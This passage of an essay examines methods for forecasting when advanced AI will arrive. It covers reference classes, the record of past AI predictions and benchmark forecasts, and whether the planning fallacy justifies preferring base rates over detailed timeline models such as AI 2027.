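The longer list also overlaps with Hanson's. Domesticated plants made farming possible and steam was central to industry, so two of the technologies that count as "normal" helped cause the largest changes in growth on record. Steam took about sixty years to affect productivity noticeably, yet it contributed to a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. A technology can therefore be adopted slowly and still change growth drastically, so the two classes conflict less than the disagreement between the people who cite them suggests.

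### Has the class predicted anything?

A reference class deserves more trust if somebody has used it to make a forecast that came true. We can test Hanson's method by pretending to use it in 1700. Knowing only hunting, farming and the 240-fold speed-up between them, we would predict that world output would double in a little under four years in the next growth mode. At its fastest, from 1950 to the early 1970s, output doubled in about fifteen years. The prediction is too fast by a factor of four, but it is far better than assuming output would keep doubling every 900 years, as it did under farming. However, this is a single test, and Hanson defined the modes after seeing all three.

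The comparison with electricity has passed a fairer test. By the late 1980s computers were common in firms, but productivity had hardly risen. In 1990 David argued from the history of the electric motor that the gains would come once firms had reorganized. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. This is one success, and it concerned the effects of a technology that already existed, so it is no evidence of how well the reference class would predict an invention date.

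### Using several classes

A forecaster who can't choose one reference class may use several, which at least shows how much depends on the choice. But averaging their predictions can mislead. If she thinks AGI is equally likely to transform the economy within weeks, as in Hanson's next growth mode, or over forty years, as with electricity, the average is about twenty years, which neither class supports. Her forecast should keep both possibilities, with little probability in between. She also needs a reason for thinking them equally likely, which has to come from knowledge of AI.

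It often makes more sense to use different reference classes for different stages. Suppose a forecaster uses whatever method she trusts for invention and expects AI that could do most office work by 2035. She can then use electricity as the reference class for adoption and add forty years, which gives 2075 for AI's use in half of all offices. This estimate assumes that AI won't do much of the reorganizing itself. If AI halves the delay, only the adoption date changes, to 2055.

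## Past AI forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers have published predicted dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. A forecast was early if its predicted date came before the event, and late if it came after.

AGI hasn't arrived, so the only AGI forecasts already proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. A 1960 forecast that AGI would take 500 years may have been much too pessimistic, but nobody can show that until AGI exists. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as a score on a particular exam, are a fairer test because the record can show errors in either direction.

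### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. This took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

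Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, read these predictions in their original context and concluded that people often exaggerate them. Simon followed his famous sentence about machines doing any work with a prediction that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But people can keep a comparative advantage in jobs that machines can also do, so Simon may still have meant that machines would be able to do any work. Either way, the machines of 1980 couldn't do most human work.

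The most extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this. A researcher who had spent time with the journalist said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so we don't know what he believed in 1970.

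Some early optimists based their dates on a theory that chess contained the essence of intelligent thought, so a program that mastered it would reveal principles they could apply everywhere. This inside view was wrong mainly about what mastering chess would lead to. Computers eventually mastered the game, but the programs that did so could do almost nothing else.

Simon and Minsky weren't typical of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group's forecasts had proved too early by 1992 and the second group's by 2022, but the largest group may still turn out to be right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was right when he wrote in 1963 that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons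 within a decade or two.

Famous failures are a poor sample of past AI forecasts, because people repeat predictions like Simon's and Minsky's for being bold and wrong. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write their expectations down.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

To look beyond the famous cases, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI*. They reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

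Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace's *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

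Armstrong found that the predictions differed depending on who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of the predictions from that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The groups are small, but these differences don't support the claim that expertise has no effect on the dates people choose. They also don't show which group's dates are more accurate.

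Armstrong and Sotala also compared the predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that both groups placed AI a similar number of years ahead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with dates before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failed group leaves out most of the long forecasts. The forecasters also weren't independent of one another. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 predictions in one version of the collection to three sources: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who talked to each other in the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

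Forecasters could keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away without being wrong. If AGI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the correct median forecast would be twenty years away every year until it arrived. But at that rate, the chance of AGI not arriving between 1956 and 2026 would have been only about 9%, so the long wait is some evidence against the 3.4% figure, though it doesn't prove the figure was unreasonable.

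### Driverless cars

Companies developing driverless cars also announced dates that were too early. In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a driverless ride-hailing service for 2021, but Argo AI, the company developing its technology, shut down in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started carrying passengers in a small fleet in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

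By 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Brin was three years too early if he meant the first public service in one area. If he meant cars that most people could use, his forecast still hadn't come true after fourteen years.

All these forecasts came from companies planning their own products. The companies also wanted to attract investors and staff, so the dates may have been partly salesmanship. Like the predictions of Simon and Minsky, these forecasts are famous partly because they failed.

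### The MATH benchmark

Forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low, at least since 2021. Earlier forecasts showed little sign of this. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 AI questions settled by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organized a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual score was 50.3%, far outside the range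 they had thought likely.

Google published that result on the day the forecast closed. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But their forecasts for later years were also far too low. They had expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, and the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Barnett (2021) asked a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, which resolved at 94.8%.

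The platform limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may have contributed to the first miss but doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Lifland, who took part, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the score for 2026 with no such limit. They put 50.3% at about their 75th percentile, so they considered it a fairly high score even for four years later.

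Progress on the other three benchmarks was closer to the forecasts. AI scored about 68% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, when forecasters had expected 57%. It also did somewhat better than expected at recognizing actions in videos, but it improved more slowly than expected at recognizing images subtly altered to fool it.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He had looked at trends and listed specific improvements that researchers might make, with a guess at how much each would help. He identified most of the right ones but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU. With only two questions,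 his success could have been luck, but it shows that a forecaster could do well after the previous year's surprise.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and nearer-term developments. Some were subject specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the progress AI actually made on four of those questions.

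| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 2.3% probability happen about once in 43 tries, so one surprise doesn't refute a forecast of 2.3%. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. But better language models raised scores on all the tests together. If the four results always occurred together or not at all, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters therefore seem to have made one large mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

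The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't have a general habit of underestimating technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This result is weak evidence about AI, because assuming no change would have done very badly on the four AI questions in the table.

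### More recent panels

Experts were still underestimating AI progress on some benchmarks in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

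A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a system's true ability could easily be well above or below its score. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but the result doesn't show that AI had made five years' worth of progress in a few weeks.

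In a later round of the panel, in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon measured by METR would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a value of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate since 2019. Doubling every four months, as in recent years, would have taken the horizon past six hours by the end of 2026. So choosing which part of a trend to extend can matter as much as deciding to use a trend.

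People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
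| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Ordinary computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters' largest error was about revenue, partly because they had an out-of-date figure for it. But even people unusually optimistic about AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

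Their overestimate for software problems may partly reflect faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores hadn't got closer to 90%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, so a system that hadn't seen the expected answers might not score much above 84%.

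### Forecasters who graded themselves

The AI 2027 scenario includes many dated predictions, so its authors could start checking it within a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measured progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places in mid-2027, 27 months after publication, would instead happen after about 42 months, in autumn 2028. This assumes a constant pace, but the team moved its forecasts earlier during 2026 because AI progress seemed to be speeding up.

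The average combines errors in both directions. The scenario had coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 82% at the end of September, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*. That score is slightly higher than Epoch AI's figure for the end of the year because it came from a setup that makes several attempts and picks one. AI companies' revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted, according to a reply from the AI 2027 side on the blog Second Thoughts.

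Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about the years to 2026. Some of its events came sooner than he expected. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024. The increase in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten calls the 2021 scenario a striking success overall, though the blog's author co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo.

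OpenAI also judged its own forecast. In 2025, it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. The technical project seems to have finished on time, but OpenAI chose both the goal and the measure.

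### Misjudging AI's effect on programmers

Forecasters often have to rely on programmers' own reports to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 METR tested how accurate such reports are. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%.

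The random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and the AI tools of early 2025. It doesn't show how much AI changes programmers' speed in general, and the estimate was uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39% slower. The developers' mistake is striking because they were still wrong after doing the work. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had been even more optimistic, predicting time savings of nearly 40%.

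In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new participants about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some withheld tasks they especially wanted to use it for. METR therefore thought the results probably understated the benefit.

The first trial came out after AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project said it showed that their estimate of AI's effect in early 2025 was too high. A reader of the project's blog noted that staff estimates for a later Anthropic model ranged from 30% to 700%. A timeline model that depends on such estimates could easily be wrong in either direction.

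### Did the method make a difference?

The table compares forecasts made by different methods.

| Forecaster | Main method | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Judgment, with a theory of thinking | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Trend in computing power | Human-level AI by 2010 | Not by 2010 | Early |
| Ford, 2016 | Company plan | Driverless ride-hailing in 2021 | Project ended in 2022 | Early |
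| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Mixed, including trends and base rates | 12.7% on MATH in 2022 | 50.3% | Late |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mixed judgment | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in 2025 | Late |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Mixed judgment | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | At least 33% | Late |
| AI 2027, 2025 | Scenario with a model | Milestones for 2025 | About 65% of the pace | Early |
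| OpenAI, 2025 | Company plan | Research intern by September 2026 | Met by its own measure | On time |

The forecasters in the table used different methods on different questions, so the table doesn't show that one method is best. For example, Moravec extended a trend to predict human-level AI and was too early, while the people who forecast MATH scores were predicting something much narrower. A fair comparison would need many forecasters to use each method on the same questions.

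*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases. Armstrong says one of the paper's lessons is that models are superior to expert judgment, but five cases chosen for their fame can't establish that. An Open Philanthropy study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead found that many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. Sarma and colleagues also say that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts.

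Forecasters missed the 2022 jump in scores on the MATH benchmark, though it came largely from a bigger model and much more mathematical training text. Those changes are closer to what Armstrong and Sotala called "grind" (steady work) than to "insight", so the miss doesn't fit another common idea, that people can predict grind but not insight. Armstrong and Sotala argued that anyone forecasting AI from steady trends has to show that no new insight is needed.

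Base rates might have improved the MATH forecasts by making them more optimistic. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. The commenter picked this example after seeing the MATH result, and one case isn't a base rate. Still, a forecaster who had collected such cases in 2021 would have had reason to allow for a much higher score on MATH.

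Whether forecasts were too early or too late also seems to have depended on the kind of task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it could do so by 2021. But they expected it to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and it still couldn't at the time of the comparison. Moving all the forecasts earlier, or all of them later, would have made some of them less accurate.

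### Benchmark dates and AGI dates

AI has recently reached benchmark scores earlier than forecasters expected, but this alone doesn't show that AGI will also come sooner than people expect, because an AGI forecast also depends on how benchmark scores relate to general ability. For example, AI scored 50% on the MATH benchmark three years before the Hypermind forecasters expected. Someone who thought AGI would follow soon after such a score should have moved their AGI date earlier, but someone who thought the main obstacle was learning from experience on the job had much less reason to.

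The two kinds of forecast have missed in opposite directions over the same period. Experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, while Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates his prediction as mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI's abilities are very uneven.

The forecasting surveys also give little reason to put more trust in the AGI dates of people who predict benchmarks well. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

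## Whether the planning fallacy is a reason to prefer base rates for AI timelines

Past AI forecasts have missed in both directions, so their record doesn't tell a forecaster which way to correct a new one. The planning fallacy seems to, and it is the starting point of an argument for preferring base rates:

1. People who estimate from a plan expect to finish too soon.
2. Detailed AI timeline models share the causes of that error.
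3. AGI has a usable reference class, which gives a less biased estimate.
4. No other correction works as well.

If all four claims are true, base rates should get more weight than detailed models in forecasting AGI. The experiments on students support the claim about planners reasonably well, at least for completion dates. They can't establish the other three, which are about AI and the alternatives to base rates.

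### Who makes the argument

As a general rule, *Planning Fallacy* advises people to look at how long completed projects of similar type and scale took, rather than add up time estimates for sub-tasks. A forecaster who followed this advice for AI would give up any model that adds up the times between milestones.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the AI 2027 forecast, raises the same concern about a particular model. It cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. The critique argues that building superintelligence will be an extremely complex project, and that dividing it into a few milestones and estimating each one is "fertile territory for Hofstadter's Law". One of AI 2027's authors replied that the law was basically the planning fallacy and that the criticism was reasonable. To the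 extent that the team's forecasts came from something like planning, he wrote, "we probably have a bias we need to correct for". He wanted to think more about how much the forecasts relied on planning of that kind.

The critique argues for later dates but offers no base rate to replace the model. Hanson offered one in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked researchers with twenty years in a field how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. They typically said 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. From this "outside view calculation" he concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and possibly many centuries.

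Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers who were asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years. She suggested that the direct question may make people think as they do about their own projects, and so answer too optimistically. But she also listed several other possible explanations, including that researchers have good reasons to expect progress to speed up, and that both questions are hopelessly difficult. She proposed asking both kinds of question about things that people could check sooner, to find out which kind of answer is more reliable.

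### Are AI forecasters planners?

The planning fallacy may not apply to most people who publish AI timelines, because they aren't building AGI. In the 1994 experiments, students who predicted when other students would finish their work were too pessimistic. But an outsider can still think like a planner by imagining how somebody would do the work.

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) is a dialogue in which three forecasters discussed when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave 40. Cotra thought Kokotajlo might be reasoning "I can see how it would be done" and concluding that it was only a few years away. She didn't think such reasoning was a good guide to what happens in the real world.

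Kokotajlo partly agreed. He had assumed that at least one AI company would enthusiastically pursue the fastest route to AGI, but the companies had been slower and less committed. "I think basically I fell for the planning fallacy", he wrote, adding that he had also put too much faith in efficient markets. He thought the mistake had made his timeline a few years too short but didn't explain most of his disagreement with Cotra.

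The staff of AI companies are closest to the students in the experiments because they forecast work they are doing themselves. Driverless car companies also forecast their own work, and their dates were too early, although OpenAI met its deadline for an AI research intern by its own measure. Company forecasts may also be partly salesmanship. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company heads have every reason to state the shortest timelines they can, since they need investors. If so, we should discount their forecasts, but that would be no reason to change the forecast of an independent researcher who used none of their dates.

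### What a trend already includes

In the dialogue, Erdil objected that Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law is the wrong tool for extrapolating trends, since nobody expects the slope of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to halve tomorrow because of the planning fallacy.

Suppose that time horizons have doubled every four months, and that researchers spent a third of that time on problems they hadn't expected. The four months already include the time spent on those problems, so a forecaster who stretches the next doubling to six months to allow for surprises would be counting such delays twice.

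Kokotajlo has since said that his forecast has two parts. His shortest timelines assume that researchers already have the ingredients for AGI and only need to assemble them, and he accepts that the planning fallacy fully applies there. His timelines of five years or more come from extrapolating trends. He thinks the right correction for a plan is to double or triple its estimate. If the right correction were tenfold, he would drop the plan and use the trends. For example, if a plan gives three years and a trend gives seven, the tenfold correction would raise the plan's estimate to 30 years, but the trend's would still be seven. One critic agreed that Hofstadter's law doesn't apply to trends, but still thought Kokotajlo had allowed too little for it in his shortest timelines.

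A forecaster who extends a trend can leave things out too, because she has to decide what level counts as AGI, but the resulting error is usually smaller. A student who overlooks half the work on a thesis will take about twice as long as planned. If AGI needs a time horizon twice as long as the forecaster thought, her forecast will be off by one doubling, or four months at the recent pace. But if AGI depends on an ability that doesn't improve along with time horizons, the trend can't be used to estimate how long AGI will take.

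Growing effort has a similar effect. Let $W$ be the amount of work left, in years at today's level of effort, and suppose that effort grows continuously at a rate $g$. The time needed is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + gW)}{g}$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs ten more years of work at the current level of effort, and it really needs twenty. If effort stays constant, the date slips by ten years. If effort doubles every three years, ten years of work takes 5.2 years and twenty takes 7.5, so the date slips by only 2.3 years. This understates the delay a little, because ideas may get harder to find and doubling the staff rarely doubles the output. But the effort going into a student's thesis doesn't grow this way, so the percentage by which students overran their estimates doesn't carry over to AI.

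### Steps the model leaves out

The case for treating a timeline model as a plan is stronger when forecasters estimate the time between its milestones by judgment. AI 2027's forecast did this for the stages leading to superintelligence. It estimated how long each stage would take people working without AI, then divided by the expected speed-up in research from AI. The table uses the median estimates as the critique reports them. The last column shows how much later superintelligence would be forecast to arrive if a stage needed twice as much work, calculated with the speed-up at the start of that stage. Speed-ups grow during each stage, so the actual delay would be shorter.

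| Stage | Time without AI's help | Speed-up at the start | Delay if the work doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a superhuman coder | 30 to 75 months | 1.05 to 1.6 times | Up to 6 years |
| To a superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | Up to 8 months |
| To a superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | Up to 9 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | Up to 5 months |

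If the speed-ups are right, an error in the 95-year estimate hardly changes the forecast, while the same proportional error in the first stage could change it by years. So a forecaster who applies Hofstadter's law to this model should apply it mainly to the first stage.

The critique's main objection was to the speed-ups themselves. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is that the parts of a process you can't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI could speed up all but 2% of the 95 years of work, that 2% would still take almost two years, much longer than the few months the model allows for the whole stage. The critique lists work that the model may leave out, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs.

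The critic's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdraws part of this objection. It reports that the milestones were supposed to cover all the tasks that might hold up the research, so a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. This answers the worry about what happens after each milestone, but it makes the milestones harder to reach. Lifland also said he hadn't put much effort into defining which activities they included. So the model probably shares a cause of the planning fallacy, and the omissions are likely to matter most in the early stages, where delays add the most time.

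Researchers can't see some steps until they get close to them. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success, from recognizing images to passing the bar exam, also reveals more of what human-level AI requires, so the goal seems further away as the field advances. It cites self-driving cars as a precedent. This would make early forecasts too short even if the forecasters had no wish to finish soon.

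### Does AGI have a usable reference class?

Reference class forecasting has the best track record when forecasters could draw on dozens of finished, well-documented projects similar to the new one and had to predict only a few years ahead. AGI would be the first of its kind, people disagree about which comparisons are closest, and some forecasts of it look decades ahead.

Flyvbjerg's railway figures compare what planners predicted with what happened, so he can use them to correct a new plan. Davidson's list of technologies records only how long each took from a chosen start. Because it contains no forecasts, it can suggest a different date for AGI but can't show how biased timeline models are. To correct a timeline model as Flyvbjerg corrects a railway budget, someone would need a few dozen earlier models of similar detail and the dates when the technologies they forecast arrived.

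There are hardly any such models, and people disagree about how to score them. Cotra said in the dialogue that Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010, was looking very good. Erdil replied that if AI reached that level around 2037, it would have taken 49 years, more than twice the 22 Moravec predicted. By contrast, the date Cotra's own model predicted now seems too late. Two unresolved forecasts that may have missed in opposite directions aren't enough to calculate a correction factor.

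Hanson's calculation is better in one way, because it uses AI's own past rather than that of other technologies. But the rate comes from researchers' impressions. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) describes the survey as small and informal, and says Hanson asked people in various social settings. The answers he collected imply about 372 years to human-level AI, whereas a larger and more systematic survey using the same method implied 36. A forecaster who adopted the 372-year figure to avoid a detailed model's optimism might have introduced a larger error in the other direction.

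The meaning of "current rates" is also unclear when the inputs are growing. Researchers' computing power had grown roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years they were asked about. If that growth continued for 372 years, computing power would increase by a factor of about $10^{56}$, far more than people could build. If it stopped, the past rate of progress would no longer be a guide. Extending the researchers' answers in a straight line doesn't fit either case.

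Hanson has also used earlier periods of excitement about AI as a reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that on the outside view the current boom doesn't look different from previous ones. None of those led to AGI, which is a reason for some doubt that this one will. But the class can't contain any successes, because we would only be forecasting AGI's arrival if no earlier boom had produced it. The same argument would therefore have applied in any boom, including one that was about to produce AGI.

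Base rates may still deserve weight in forecasting AI timelines, as a separate estimate that doesn't rely on the details of any model. But there is no record showing that AI forecasts corrected with them would have been more accurate, and that kind of record is what makes Flyvbjerg's correction convincing.

### Other ways to correct a model

A modeller can also allow for unknown problems directly. AI 2027's team adjusted its forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive to account for factors outside its models. The follow-up to the critique lists three adjusted medians, 2028, 2030 and 2033. The ranges extend further after the medians than before them, starting in 2026 or 2027 and ending in 2040 in one case and after 2050 in the other two.

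A modeller who uses judgment to add time for delays may add too little. Fewer than half of the thesis students finished even by the dates they gave for the worst case.

Erdil's allowance was much larger. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would think something like Davidson's takeoff model, which expands Cotra's compute-based model, had captured most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he said, he would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If the model was importantly wrong, he expected a much longer wait, because he saw no other clear path to AGI. When Habryka, who led the discussion, asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing things down, Erdil said his attitude was "there could be a lot of factors I'm missing".

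We can see roughly what this implies. Suppose the model gives an 85% chance within 40 years. For the combined chance to be 50%, Erdil's other half has to give about 15%:

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.50$$

His median therefore depends heavily on that 15%, which doesn't come from any model. The early part of his forecast depends on it less. If the model gives a 20% chance within five years, the combined chance is at least 10%, even if the other half of the forecast gives no chance at all. Doubt about a model can therefore push the median back by decades without making the chance of an early date negligible.

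Cotra added that uncertainty should lengthen short forecasts most. If the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, uncertainty about almost any detail is a reason to expect more, because there is little room for it to happen sooner. Erdil asked why this wouldn't be just as true of twenty years. She said it might be, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes across society happening in twenty years than in four. She used this loose base rate to adjust a model rather than replace it.

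Another correction uses the forecaster's own record. Some software teams estimate tasks in "ideal days", on which nothing goes wrong, and compare last month's estimates with what they finished. A team that planned 20 ideal days of work and completed ten will double its next estimates. AI forecasters can do something similar by checking a model's short-term predictions. The AI 2027 team found that progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, which implies that the remaining waits should be about 1.5 times as long ($1/0.65$). One year of milestones is a short record, and progress seems to have sped up since, but the factor comes from data about the same model and technology.

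This kind of checking can also show that a forecaster has been too cautious. One of AI 2027's authors objected to Hofstadter's law because his median for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so lengthening the old forecast would have made it worse. He also said he had underpredicted benchmark scores and AI's effects in the real world. Those observed outcomes are better evidence of excessive caution than the change in his median, since 2060 could still turn out to be closer. The critic conceded that a history of underprediction is valid evidence against applying the law, and might even justify applying it in reverse. But he thought the gap between AI's test scores and its practical usefulness suggested that AGI is further off than people had realized.

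Nobody has tested the other corrections against base rates on a large set of technology forecasts, so the claim that none of them works as well as base rates is unproven. For AI, however, the other corrections can use evidence about the model at hand, which a list of other technologies can't provide.

### Two different conclusions

People can draw two conclusions from the planning fallacy, and each needs different support. The modest conclusion is that forecasters should widen their distributions and move them somewhat later, while the more ambitious one is that they should use base rates instead of models.

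| Claim | Wider and somewhat later forecasts | Base rates over models |
|---|---|---|
| People who estimate from a plan expect to finish too soon | Needed for "later" | Needed |
| AI models share the causes of that error | Needed for "later", but only for some parts of the model | Needed for most of the model |
| AGI has a usable reference class | Not needed | Needed |
| No other correction works as well | Not needed | Needed |

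Widening the range of forecast dates needs the least support. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody should be sure when transformative AI will arrive, because there isn't enough evidence. That would be true even if forecasters had no bias toward early or late dates.

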